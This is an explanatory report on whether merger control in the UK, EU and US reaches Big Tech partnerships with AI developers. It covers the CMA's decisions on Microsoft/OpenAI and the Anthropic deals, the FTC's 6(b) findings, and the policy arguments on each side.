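# AI partnerships and merger control: did large technology companies gain control of AI developers without review?

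## How the deals are built and what merger review covers

Merger control is the law that lets a public authority examine a deal that joins two businesses and, if necessary, block or undo it. Since 2019 Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia have made deals with AI developers, the companies that build large general-purpose AI models. They have taken minority stakes, signed contracts for computing power, licensed technology and hired whole teams, but they have seldom bought the developer itself. Competition authorities in the UK, the European Union and the United States have had to work out whether arrangements like these count as mergers.

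Microsoft invested over $13 billion in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, between July 2019 and October 2024. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began looking into the relationship in December 2023 and closed the case in March 2025 without assessing its effect on competition, because it concluded that it had no jurisdiction, meaning no legal power to review the deal. In its published decision, *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the CMA expressly warned that this was not a finding that the partnership raises no competition concerns. The CMA also took no action over Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, a smaller developer, but in that case it had jurisdiction, assessed the effects and found no problem, as the law firm Linklaters reported in *The rise of 'intelligent' partnerships*.

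### Stakes, cloud contracts and hired teams

Competition authorities use the word "partnership" for a set of contracts between an AI developer and a cloud provider that remain separate companies. Cloud providers rent out computing power, and the main ones here are Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The partnership usually starts with a minority stake, which often carries few or no votes. In 2025, Microsoft had no right to appoint a director of OpenAI, and its votes covered only the usual protections for a financial investor. Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in two payments in September 2023 and March 2024. According to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Amazon received convertible notes, which are loans that can convert into shares, in this case non-voting shares. It also gained a right to consult with and advise Anthropic's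 management on significant business issues.

The stake comes with a cloud contract, under which the developer rents computing power from its investor. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive supplier until January 2025, when the companies agreed to give Microsoft a right of first refusal on new capacity instead. Microsoft remained the exclusive supplier of computing for OpenAI's API, through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. Amazon became Anthropic's primary cloud provider under a non-exclusive contract. Some contracts include a cloud commitment, a promise by the developer to spend a set sum on its investor's cloud, so part of the investor's cash comes back to it as revenue.

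The deals also include licences and revenue shares. Microsoft held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, with some exceptions, and each company received a share of the other's revenue from it. Amazon obtained a non-exclusive licence to use Anthropic's models in its own services, and Anthropic agreed to offer its models to Amazon's cloud customers.

Developers accept such terms because they need chips and capital on a scale that few companies other than large cloud providers can supply. Ordinary processors cannot feasibly train or run models of this size. The work takes large numbers of specialised chips, networked in data centres to compute in parallel. In January 2025 the CMA provisionally found that Microsoft, Amazon and Google all held strong positions in renting out that kind of capacity. Developers also need far more money than they earn. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was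 about $3.5 billion. In October of that year it raised $6.6 billion from investors and arranged a $4.4 billion credit line with banks. Three months later it announced Stargate, a joint venture to build data centres for it in the United States with an initial $100 billion.

In an acqui-hire, the buyer hires a start-up's founders and core technical staff and usually takes a non-exclusive licence to its technology, but does not buy the company. In December 2025 the chip maker Nvidia announced a $20 billion deal of this kind with Groq, a start-up that makes chips for running AI models. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its leaders. The law firm Goodwin noted in *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) that the deal triggered no merger filing.

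### The United Kingdom

Companies in the UK can generally choose whether to notify a merger, so the CMA often has to find deals itself. Before it can act, it must establish a "relevant merger situation". This requires that two businesses have ceased to be distinct, meaning one has gained some control over the other, and that the deal passes a size test.

UK law recognises three levels of control. The lowest, material influence, is the ability to materially affect a company's commercial policy, for example its strategy, budget or choice of senior managers. De facto control is the ability to determine that policy without owning a majority of the votes. A controlling interest generally means more than half of the votes. Moving up from one level to the next can count as a new merger, which gives the CMA another chance to review the relationship.

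The CMA's *Mergers* (2025), its current guidance on jurisdiction, explains where material influence comes from. A shareholder with more than 25% of the votes can generally block special resolutions, which companies often need for major decisions. Below 25%, the CMA looks for additional factors, such as a board seat, and it has only rarely found material influence below 15%. Influence can also arise from dependence. A company may rely so heavily on one investor's money, or on one supplier for an important input, that the investor or supplier can influence its decisions by threatening to withdraw. A cloud contract can therefore count towards control in the UK even where the shares carry no votes. Dependence is enough only if it gives the investor a real ability to influence strategic decisions.

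A deal needs to pass only one of the size tests, which changed on 1 January 2025. The old tests, set out in the *Enterprise Act 2002* as it stood in 2024, still apply to deals that closed before that date, according to the CMA's *Mergers guidance on jurisdiction and procedure* (2025). The new tests are in the Act's current *Part 3 Mergers*.

| Test | In 2024 | Since 1 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
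| Turnover | The target's UK turnover exceeds £70 million | The target's UK turnover exceeds £100 million |
| Share of supply | The two businesses together supply or buy at least 25% of some good or service in the UK, and the deal increases that share | The same, and at least one of the businesses has UK turnover above £10 million |
| Hybrid | Did not exist | One business supplies or buys at least 33% of some good or service in the UK and has UK turnover above £350 million; the other has a link to the UK |

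Under the share-of-supply test, the CMA may choose any reasonable description of the goods or services, which need not match a market as economists define it, and may measure shares by value, capacity or even number of employees. But both businesses must supply or buy the same kind of goods or services, so the test does not cover a purely vertical link, such as one between a seller of computing power and a customer that sells none. The hybrid test does not require this overlap, which is probably the most important change in the table for partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers.

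The CMA also has only four months to refer a completed merger for an in-depth investigation. The period runs from completion or, if the companies did not disclose the deal, from when the material facts became public or reached the CMA. The CMA can extend it in some circumstances. The law firm Macfarlanes pointed out in *Open and shut?* that by late 2023 the deadline had long passed for the influence Microsoft acquired over OpenAI in 2019.

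The regulator considers whether a deal substantially lessens competition in a UK market only if the deal meets all of these conditions. A realistic prospect of such harm is enough to send the case to an in-depth investigation, where the panel can find against the deal only if harm is more likely than not.

In January 2026 the UK government proposed replacing the open-ended tests for material influence and share of supply with closed lists of criteria, according to *Government Proposes Reset of the UK's Competition Regime* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Willkie. The change may matter less for AI than it sounds, because the proposed list for material influence would still include commercial and financial arrangements. *Refining the UK competition regime*, a commentary in Mondaq, concluded that the CMA would still have had grounds to open its AI partnership cases.

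### The European Union

EU law calls a merger a "concentration", meaning a deal that brings a lasting change of control. The EU Merger Regulation of 2004 defines control as the possibility of exercising decisive influence over a business through rights, contracts or other means. Decisive influence is a stricter test than material influence. An investor typically meets it with a majority of the votes, or with a veto over the budget, the business plan or the appointment of senior managers.

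The European Commission, which applies the Regulation, accepts in its 2008 jurisdictional notice that economic dependence can produce control when very important long-term supply agreements or credit are combined with structural links between the companies. A stake plus a cloud contract could in principle fit that description. In practice, the developer would have to be unable to set its own strategy against the investor's wishes, and Linklaters thought in 2024 that the AI partnerships at most resembled minority stakes that give no control in the EU sense.

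The companies must also meet one of two turnover tests. Under the main test, their combined worldwide turnover must exceed €5 billion, and at least two of them must each have more than €250 million in the EU. The alternative test lowers those figures to €2.5 billion and €100 million but adds minimum sales in at least three member states. Neither test is met if each company makes more than two-thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state. Neither test includes the deal's price or the companies' market shares. A national authority can still refer smaller deals to the Commission, sometimes after using a call-in power, which lets it review deals below the normal thresholds.

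Goodwin noted that the draft guidelines the Commission published in April 2026 name non-controlling minority stakes as a possible source of competitive harm. The guidelines concern how the Commission assesses a merger, so they would not by themselves give it jurisdiction over a stand-alone minority stake.

### The United States

US law separates the duty to notify a deal from the power to challenge it. The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires the parties to large acquisitions to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, and then to wait before closing. The minimum deal size for notification rose from $126.4 million to $133.9 million on 17 February 2026, according to Skadden's *FTC Announces 2026 HSR Notification Thresholds and Filing Fees* (2026). For deals up to $535.5 million, notification also depends on the size of the parties. Bracewell's *FTC Announces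 HSR Notification Threshold and Filing Fee Increases for 2026* gives the general rule as at least $267.8 million in sales or assets on one side and at least $26.8 million on the other. Above $535.5 million, the size of the parties doesn't matter.

The Act contains no general test of control, so a small minority stake can require a filing if it costs enough. But the threshold counts only certain things, which Morrison Foerster's *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026* (2026) lists as voting securities, assets and non-corporate interests. Much of the structure of AI deals falls between those categories:

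- Shares that carry no vote for directors, and cannot convert into shares that do, are not voting securities. Under the HSR rules an investor can also buy securities that convert into voting shares without filing, though the later conversion may need a filing of its own.
- A non-corporate interest is a stake in a partnership or a limited liability company. It counts only if it gives the buyer control, which the rules define as a right to at least half of the profits, or of the assets if the entity dissolves. OpenAI's for-profit arm began as a limited partnership and later became a limited liability company.
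- A non-exclusive licence combined with job offers fits none of the categories on its face, in Goodwin's reading, which is why many acqui-hires go unreported. No court or agency has settled whether the combination can amount to buying "assets". Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said in January 2026 that no single rule fits every such deal, according to Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire*.

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger statute, prohibits acquisitions of shares or assets whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". It applies even to deals that require no filing, and the agencies can sue after a deal has closed. The section exempts shares that an investor buys solely as an investment and does not use to lessen competition.

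### An invented deal under the three regimes

In a hypothetical deal, a large cloud provider pays $4 billion for non-voting shares in an AI developer, and the developer promises to spend the whole sum on the investor's cloud over five years. The investor gets no board seat and no veto. The developer earns £15 million a year in the UK and €40 million in the EU. The investor earns billions in both, supplies 35% of the UK's cloud services, and sells hardly any AI models of its own.

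Under the 2024 UK rules, the deal is too small for the CMA to review. The developer's UK turnover of £15 million is far below the £70 million threshold. The two companies overlap only in AI models, where their combined UK share is well under the 25% threshold. The investor's large share of cloud services does not count towards that 25% because the developer sells none. The CMA would therefore not need to decide whether the cloud commitment creates material influence. It reached a similar result for Amazon and Anthropic in September 2024. It found that Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million, tried various descriptions of what the two companies supplied without finding one that reached 25%, and left the question of control open.

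Under today's UK rules, the same deal passes the hybrid test because the investor supplies more than 33% of a UK service and has more than £350 million in turnover, and the developer has UK customers. To decide whether the investor has control, the CMA would look at how much of its computing power the developer buys from the investor, how easily it could switch suppliers, and whether the investor can use that position to shape the developer's strategy. The CMA can go on to assess harm only if it finds control and acts within four months.

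The deal probably doesn't give the investor control under EU merger rules, because the investor cannot outvote other shareholders or veto decisions, and the spending promise alone is unlikely to amount to decisive influence. Even if it did, the developer's EU turnover of €40 million is below both the €250 million threshold and the alternative €100 million threshold, which at least two companies must each reach.

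In the US, the price is about thirty times the filing threshold, but the investor has acquired nothing that counts toward it, because its shares have no votes and the cloud contract is a sale of services to the developer. The parties can therefore close the deal without notifying the FTC or the Department of Justice. Either agency could still sue under section 7, but it would have to discover the terms itself, answer the argument that the shares are purely an investment, and persuade a court that a stake with no votes may substantially lessen competition.

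## Three views of the partnerships

Some regulators, academics and campaigners regard the partnerships as mergers in all but name, so they think a loophole lets deals like the invented one avoid review. Defenders reply that the deals give new AI developers the money and computing power to challenge much larger companies, and that an investor can influence a business without controlling it. Some competition lawyers share the regulators' worry but doubt that merger control is the right way to deal with it.

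### The case for treating the deals as mergers

Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, opened an inquiry into the investments in January 2024 to find out whether they let dominant firms "exert undue influence or gain privileged access" (O'Brien, 2024, *FTC launches inquiry into artificial intelligence deals such as Microsoft's OpenAI partnership*). Khan did not call the deals mergers, but her fellow commissioner Rebecca Slaughter criticised the cloud providers for designing the transactions to avoid HSR filings (Weber and Levesque, *Cloud service-AI partnerships*). Google and Amazon had both taken convertible notes in Anthropic, so neither had to file at the time. In July 2024, US, UK and EU authorities promised in a *Joint Statement on Competition in Generative AI Foundation Models and AI Products* to check that partnerships were not "sidestepping merger enforcement".

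In April 2024 the CMA counted more than 90 partnerships involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It feared that these companies might use partnerships to "quash competitive threats", including threats that might never materialise. Some of them had a motive, because AI could disrupt markets they already dominate, and some also control the inputs that a challenger would need. The CMA suspected that firms had structured some deals to avoid merger rules, but it also accepted that such partnerships might be essential to the success of independent developers.

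Critics outside government go further. The AI Now Institute's *Aggressively Weaponizing Scaled Assets to Lock In Absolute Advantage* describes "clever lawyering", such as taking a share of profits instead of equity, or hiring a company's team instead of buying the company. In *AI and Market Concentration*, Von Thun, Radsch and Nie want authorities to use existing merger laws to scrutinise partnerships and block them if necessary.

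*Control Capture and Competition* (2026), a law review essay, makes a legal argument for this position. By analogy with agency law and corporate law, it proposes that de facto control of another firm should trigger merger review when that control produces anticompetitive results. But merger control is supposed to stop harm before it happens, and a test that requires anticompetitive results would often apply too late.

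### What the FTC found

The best evidence for the critics comes from the inquiry that Khan opened. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act allows the agency to demand documents and written answers from companies without accusing them of anything. The FTC sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. It requested their contracts and any analysis they had done of the effects on competition, and asked about their reasons for the deals and their influence over each other's decisions. The companies supplied material until September 2024, and the agency's staff published their findings in January 2025 in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. The report covered the three partnerships that appeared from press reports to be the largest.

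| Partnership | Reported investment | Reported cloud commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any commitment that came with Amazon's second $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

These sums come from company announcements and the press. Anthropic's reported commitment to Google is larger than Google's whole investment. The FTC staff called such commitments "circular spending" and noted that they may reduce what the investor stands to lose. One cloud provider thought it could resell the computing capacity, or use it itself, if its partner ran out of money. The internal documents suggest that several companies saw the investment and the cloud contract as linked. One provider put a large cloud commitment first in its list of reasons for the partnership.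 One of the companies, however, had said publicly that separate teams decided to invest and negotiated the cloud contract.

The confidential documents also revealed a good deal about the investors' rights:

- At least one partnership included consultation rights like Amazon's, and at least one gave the cloud provider advance notice of important decisions.
- More than one partnership restricted what the developer could offer to other cloud companies.
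- At least one contract had a parity clause. In effect, the developer could not launch a new model on its own service before its partner's cloud had it, or keep a substantially better version for itself.

Information and people also moved between the companies. In at least one partnership, one company placed employees inside the other, and one respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. One cloud provider received weekly figures on its partner's revenue. At least one provider had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them.

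An investor with all of these rights would have much of what a buyer wants from an acquisition. But the staff withheld most of the names to protect commercial secrets, so nobody outside the FTC can tell whether any single investor had them all. The staff noted that the companies had used their rights to different degrees, and did not conclude that any cloud provider could dictate its partner's decisions.

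Critics often cite Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to support their view. In November 2023 he said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would have "all of the rights to continue the innovation", along with the necessary people, computing power and data. Bloomberg Law's opinion piece *Microsoft’s Out-of-Box Thinking on AI Demands Full FTC Scrutiny* quotes his description of Microsoft as "below, above, and around" OpenAI and argues that it contradicts the European Commission's view that Microsoft does not control the developer. Nadella's remarks are good evidence that Microsoft could manage without OpenAI, but weaker evidence that it could tell OpenAI what to do, which is closer to the test in merger law.

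### How the deals could harm competition

The FTC staff identified three possible harms, which concern access to inputs, the cost of switching suppliers and the use of sensitive information.

A cloud provider with a stake in one developer may have a reason to keep computing power from that developer's rivals. AI chips were scarce at the time. In 2023 one provider wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of capacity and could not commit to long contracts. According to another internal document, a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of the chips. The documents show a shortage, but not that a provider held back capacity to protect its partner. Rival cloud companies could also suffer, because a contract that ties a large developer to one cloud deprives the others of a customer they may need in order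 to expand. The staff raised a similar question about engineers, whose skills are rare and who might become concentrated in a few firms.

The developer itself faces switching costs. If it has promised billions of dollars to one cloud, it has less to spend on another, and an exclusivity clause can rule out other suppliers. Amazon and Google also design AI chips that are available only through those companies' clouds, so a developer that relies on the chips has to rewrite some of its software if it leaves. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. Switching costs also bear on control, because a developer that cannot leave its investor's cloud is in a poor position to refuse the investor's requests.

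The concern about sensitive information arises because all three cloud providers also build AI models, and so may compete with the developers they fund. A provider that knows its partner's methods, customers and revenue could use that knowledge to improve its own products. One provider described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive, and another document mentions the risk of a provider "cloning" its partner's research. The evidence for this harm is more direct than for the other two, because it includes a provider's plan to train on its partner's outputs. However, the cloud providers would have some of this information even without investing, because each runs a service that sells access to many developers' models and can see how much customers use each one.

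### The case for leaving the deals alone

The FTC did not find that the partnerships had harmed competition. Its staff wrote that analyzing the effects on competition was beyond the scope of their work and would need evidence from other companies in the market. All five commissioners voted to release the findings, but the two Republicans objected to Section 5, which describes the possible harms.

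Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publishing the facts because Congress and the public deserved to know how the partnerships worked. But he argued that a quick study of three deals could not support broad conclusions about the industry, or even about the deals themselves. He wrote that readers should skip Section 5 or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He and Melissa Holyoak joined each other's statements. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, valued the detail but described the evidence as "snapshots" of a handful of partnerships.

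Ferguson's criticism seems fair on access to computing power, where the staff had found a shortage but could only speculate about its use against rivals. It is less convincing on sensitive information, where the staff had the companies' own plans. Ferguson also wrote in the same statement that the FTC must ensure that large technology companies "do not control AI innovators in order to blunt any potential competitive threats", so he was not defending the deals.

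The case for the partnerships starts with the cost of computing. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told the CMA in *Comments to the UK’s Competition and Markets Authority on Microsoft’s Partnership* (2023) that OpenAI needed outside support to build its models and that Microsoft supplied the money, the computers and legal help. The companies describe similar benefits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Microsoft's AI hardware would help with "training more capable models and making those models cheaper for our customers". Anthropic has written of its "deep collaboration" with Amazon on chips.

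Public statements like these are partly marketing, but documents the FTC obtained give them some support. One company believed that only a few developers could surpass the best existing models, and that partnerships were an important way to get enough computing power to do so. Some developers received significantly larger discounts than certain publicly advertised ones, though FTC staff could not compare them with other customers' privately negotiated discounts. Microsoft also built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI, and said in 2020 that it was among the five most powerful publicly disclosed machines in the world.

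Barnett (2026) argues in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* that the partnerships are most likely an efficient division of labour, in which large platforms supply capital and infrastructure and smaller companies develop the models. Truth on the Market's *AI Partnerships and Competition* (2024) adds that cash from Amazon and Microsoft could make Anthropic and the French developer Mistral stronger rivals to OpenAI, and that a delay of several months for merger review could do serious damage in such a fast-moving industry. It also argues that a company selling computing power benefits when its customers compete with one another. This argument is weaker for Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which also sell models, than it would be for a company that only rented out computers.

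Later evidence has weakened another of the article's arguments. In May 2024 it noted that no one had reported exclusivity or similar terms limiting other companies' access to the developers' models. The FTC later found restrictions on dealings with other companies in more than one of the three partnerships it studied. Two of the three were Anthropic's, so at least one of Anthropic's deals must have included such restrictions.

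Defenders also object to widening the law. *AI Partnerships and Competition*, a paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that extending merger control to partnerships that do not give one company control of another would create legal uncertainty and discourage useful collaboration. The paper points to new entrants, falling prices and growing rivalry as signs that AI markets are healthy. This evidence gives reason to doubt that the partnerships have done great damage so far, but it cannot show whether competition would have been stronger without them.

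### The case for other rules

The CMA acknowledged in 2024 that some partnerships might cause harm that merger control could not remedy. Teodora Groza, a legal scholar, goes further in *AI Partnerships Beyond Control Lessons from the OpenAI-Microsoft Saga*, arguing that merger control should be neither the default nor the primary tool. Groza's reason is that merger control examines the relationship between two companies, while the most serious effects fall on everyone else in the market. For example, a start-up that cannot rent chips has the same problem whether or not Microsoft controls OpenAI.

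Groza thinks the CMA was right to find no merger in that case, since OpenAI had gradually loosened its ties. It had arranged extra capacity through Oracle in 2024 and, in March 2025, announced a deal worth about $12 billion with another cloud company, CoreWeave. She does not think collaboration is suspect in itself. The sociologist Walter Powell found that, in the 1990s, biotechnology companies with fewer alliances grew more slowly. Groza writes that there would be little to worry about if the AI partnerships were open to any start-up and had no exclusivity terms.

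This suggests a rule against harmful exclusivity, which an authority could enforce while leaving the investment in place. Thibault Schrepel and Alex Pentland recommend something similar in the working-paper version of their 2025 paper, *Competition between AI foundation models*. They urge enforcers to look for exclusivity, discrimination and tying that cut rival developers off from users. They reason that a widely used model attracts more users and more revenue, which pay for further improvements, so a company that unfairly blocks its rivals early on may gain a lasting lead.

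In *A Framework for Assessing the Competitiveness of AI Partnerships*, Schrepel offers a test that an authority could apply within a merger review, rather than arguing that merger law is the wrong tool. He thinks a partnership is likely to help competition if it lets the developer keep improving its model, for example through unique data or a growing community of software developers. He thinks it is more likely to harm competition if it only boosts the developer's reputation or distribution. Here he disagrees with ICLE, which counts access to distribution channels among the benefits of the deals.

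Enforcers could also use rules on shared directors. Vickers and May (2025) reported in *AI partnerships proliferate amid lax US antitrust scrutiny* that the partnerships were an easy target for US enforcers, who had revived a neglected tool against anticompetitive corporate governance. The description fits section 8 of the Clayton Act, which generally prohibits one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations. Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years, until 2023. But companies can comply without changing the cloud contract or the investment, by giving up a seat as Microsoft did with its non-voting observer seat at OpenAI in 2024.

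Authorities can also act against the conduct of dominant firms, and in 2026 they have done so in AI. In June, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp's business interface for rival AI assistants, according to *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026). Brazil, Italy and Türkiye have also intervened over Meta's terms. None of these cases concerned a partnership, and Vaithyanathan points out that conduct enforcement comes only after a company has become dependent on its investor. The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on designated "gatekeeper" platforms in advance, but it does not cover minority stakes or computing contracts.

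Supporters of other rules therefore still need to find one that suits these partnerships. Groza concedes that no existing tool properly addresses collaborations that are neither mergers nor cartels, and that it is not obvious how to design one. Vaithyanathan sees advantages in extending merger control to cover dependence that builds up over time, but warns that a test broad enough to do this would also cover ordinary investments.

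### Where the views divide

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as control. Critics of the partnerships argue that an investor hardly needs votes if the developer depends on its computers to train the next model. Defenders look at who sets the developer's strategy and appoints its managers, and whether the developer can find another supplier. The question matters less to those who prefer conduct rules, because an exclusivity clause can shut out rivals no matter who controls the developer.

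The views also differ on what counts as a business. If a start-up's value lies mainly in its researchers and technology, a company that hires the researchers and licenses the technology may have acquired the business in substance, even though the start-up still exists. US law may allow this argument. A 2024 post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blog describes a case in which an exclusive licence to distribute a television series counted as an acquisition of assets. But the licence in an acqui-hire is usually non-exclusive, so the parties can argue that the start-up has kept its technology and lost only its staff, who were free to leave.

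## Whether a stake and a cloud contract amount to control

The CMA decided four cases about partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers between May 2024 and March 2025. It came closest to finding control in the last, on Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft conceded during that inquiry that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. The concession carried little risk, because the deadline for reviewing the 2019 deal had long passed. The CMA could review the partnership only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control, meaning the ability to determine that policy.

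### Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA examined whether Microsoft had de facto control of OpenAI through its investment, its supply of computing power and its rights over OpenAI's intellectual property. It acknowledged that there is no "bright line" between the two levels of control, so it considered how the companies behaved as well as what their contracts allowed.

Microsoft had few formal rights over OpenAI's management. The 2019 and 2021 agreements allowed it to appoint a director to the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements dropped the right. The CMA still found, from the companies' internal documents, that Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy. It removed the details from the published decision at the companies' request, so outsiders can't judge how serious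 this influence was. The CMA also saw limits to it. The nonprofit's board grew from four members to ten between December 2023 and January 2025, most of them independent, and the money OpenAI raised from other investors in October 2024 made it less dependent on Microsoft.

Events in November 2023 prompted the inquiry. On 17 November the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired him to lead a new research lab. A large majority of OpenAI's staff then threatened to follow him unless the board reinstated him and resigned, and Microsoft said publicly that it would hire any who wanted to come. On 21 November OpenAI announced Altman's return and the replacement of most of the board.

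Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but it appeared to have helped reverse the board's dismissal of Altman within four days. The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". The board had not consulted Microsoft about the dismissal and gave it less than an hour's notice of the announcement. During the crisis Microsoft dealt mainly with Altman and other executives and had very little direct contact with the directors. It gave its views on the new board only through Altman, and the CMA found that its role in choosing the new board was not decisive.

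The CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support. Its conclusion still seems reasonable, because OpenAI's own staff organised the petition and their threat to resign put great pressure on the board. But the threat was credible partly because Microsoft could offer them jobs, computers and a licence to the technology they had been working on. The episode is better evidence of what Microsoft could do in an emergency than of who normally set OpenAI's strategy.

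Supplying computing power gave Microsoft a more regular source of influence. The CMA found that control of the supply allowed Microsoft to "exert significant pressure" on OpenAI. Microsoft's conduct had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some companies that used other clouds. In January 2025, only six weeks before the decision, an agreement loosened Microsoft's exclusivity. The CMA thought this reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft, but that Microsoft could still use computing power to exert a high degree of influence.

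The evidence on intellectual property was more mixed. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which Microsoft said was aimed directly at its own business customers, and connected ChatGPT to Google Drive as well as Microsoft's OneDrive. Microsoft also cited OpenAI's partnership with Apple as a sign of OpenAI's independence. That example is weak, because the CMA found that Microsoft seemed content with the deal.

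OpenAI changed its account during the inquiry. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in relation to five "critical inputs" and gave examples of how Microsoft had used them as leverage. The CMA withheld most of this submission too. By then OpenAI was raising money elsewhere and considering a corporate restructuring, and in October it told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use that restructuring to gain more influence. OpenAI may therefore have had its own reasons for portraying Microsoft as powerful. Its first account may also have been self-interested, since a finding of control could have led to a full merger investigation.

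The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but not the power to determine its policy. It relied particularly on recent changes to the computing arrangements and on examples of OpenAI acting against Microsoft's interests. Macfarlanes expects such examples to matter in future cases. But the CMA asked whether Microsoft "currently" controlled OpenAI, and did not say whether Microsoft had controlled it in 2023, when the exclusivity was still in force.

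### Why the original investment escaped review

The CMA had two earlier opportunities to investigate. It did not investigate the 2019 investment because, according to a footnote in its decision, the AI industry was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. Microsoft sent it a briefing note on 1 February 2023, after agreeing to invest another $10 billion. The CMA again decided not to investigate, because it considered that Microsoft had probably held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and that the new agreements had not changed this.

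Each of the CMA's decisions made sense at the time. OpenAI had too little business in 2019 to raise concern, and by 2023 Microsoft's influence over it was too old to review. Together, the decisions meant that no one in the UK reviewed how Microsoft gained influence over what became the world's best-known AI developer.

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, encountered the same problem. German law covers deals that give "material competitive influence", a lower standard than control under EU law. It also has a threshold based on the price of a deal, for targets with substantial activities in Germany. The authority concluded in *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control* that Microsoft had gained such influence in 2019, or in 2021 at the latest. But OpenAI had no substantial activities in Germany until 2023, and the authority did not find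 that the link between the companies had deepened by then. It announced this on 15 November 2023, two days before Altman's dismissal, and said it would have to look again if Microsoft's influence grew. The Bundeskartellamt's *Case summary of 15 November 2023* (2023) dates the decision to 23 September.

The European Commission's inquiry into Microsoft's investment in OpenAI went no further than the question of control. *Commission launches calls for contributions on competition in virtual worlds* (2024) announced that the Commission was checking whether the investment might be reviewable as a merger. In June 2024 Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control but that "the story is not over", as Malay Mail (2024) reported. The Commission's policy brief *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds* (2024) described this as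 a preliminary conclusion that took account of Altman's dismissal and return and of Microsoft's observer seat.

Microsoft was still OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider when the EU gave its answer, so that answer did not depend on the later loosening of the contract. The Commission wanted to examine the exclusivity separately, as possible anticompetitive conduct, according to Fortune's *EU to grill Microsoft rivals about OpenAI investment* (2024).

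### Mistral and Anthropic

The other three UK cases failed for different reasons.

| Partnership | Decision | Control | Size tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | 17 May 2024 | Failed: no material influence | Not decided |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Left open | Failed: turnover and share of supply |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | Failed: no material influence | Turnover failed; share of supply left open |
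| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Failed: material influence since 2019, but no rise to de facto control | Left open |

In a small deal with Mistral, Microsoft bought €15 million of bonds that would convert into less than 1% of the shares, and Mistral agreed to use Microsoft's cloud and to offer its main commercial models there. The case matters mainly because the CMA used it to explain when a cloud contract can make a developer dependent enough for the supplier to have material influence. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), exclusivity or terms that restrict how a developer sells its technology could have that effect. Mistral bought most of its computing power elsewhere, sold its models through other platforms, and did not need Microsoft's consent for its decisions.

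The CMA applied the same reasoning to Google's investment in Anthropic. Google had non-voting shares, convertible notes, a computing contract and a right to consult Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The CMA noted in *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that other investors had the same or similar consultation rights and that their interests might differ from Google's. Most of the contact between the companies was technical, and their internal documents did not show Anthropic deferring to Google. Anthropic also appeared to have arranged its contracts to avoid depending on one supplier.

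Amazon was Anthropic's primary cloud provider, so it was a stronger candidate for material influence than Google. The CMA said that computing contracts, distribution agreements and consultation rights could all contribute to such a finding, but left open whether Amazon had material influence. Google's position doesn't settle that question, because the CMA noted in the Google case that a developer can have non-exclusive contracts with two suppliers and still be under the material influence of one or both.

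### Criticism from both sides

The Microsoft and OpenAI inquiry took 15 months from the CMA's first request for comments, but almost none of this was a formal investigation. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) dates the launch of the formal investigation to 4 March 2025 and the decision to 5 March. The delay mattered because the companies loosened their contract in the meantime and the CMA relied on the changes. Macfarlanes suggested that some of the changes might have been a response to the investigation.

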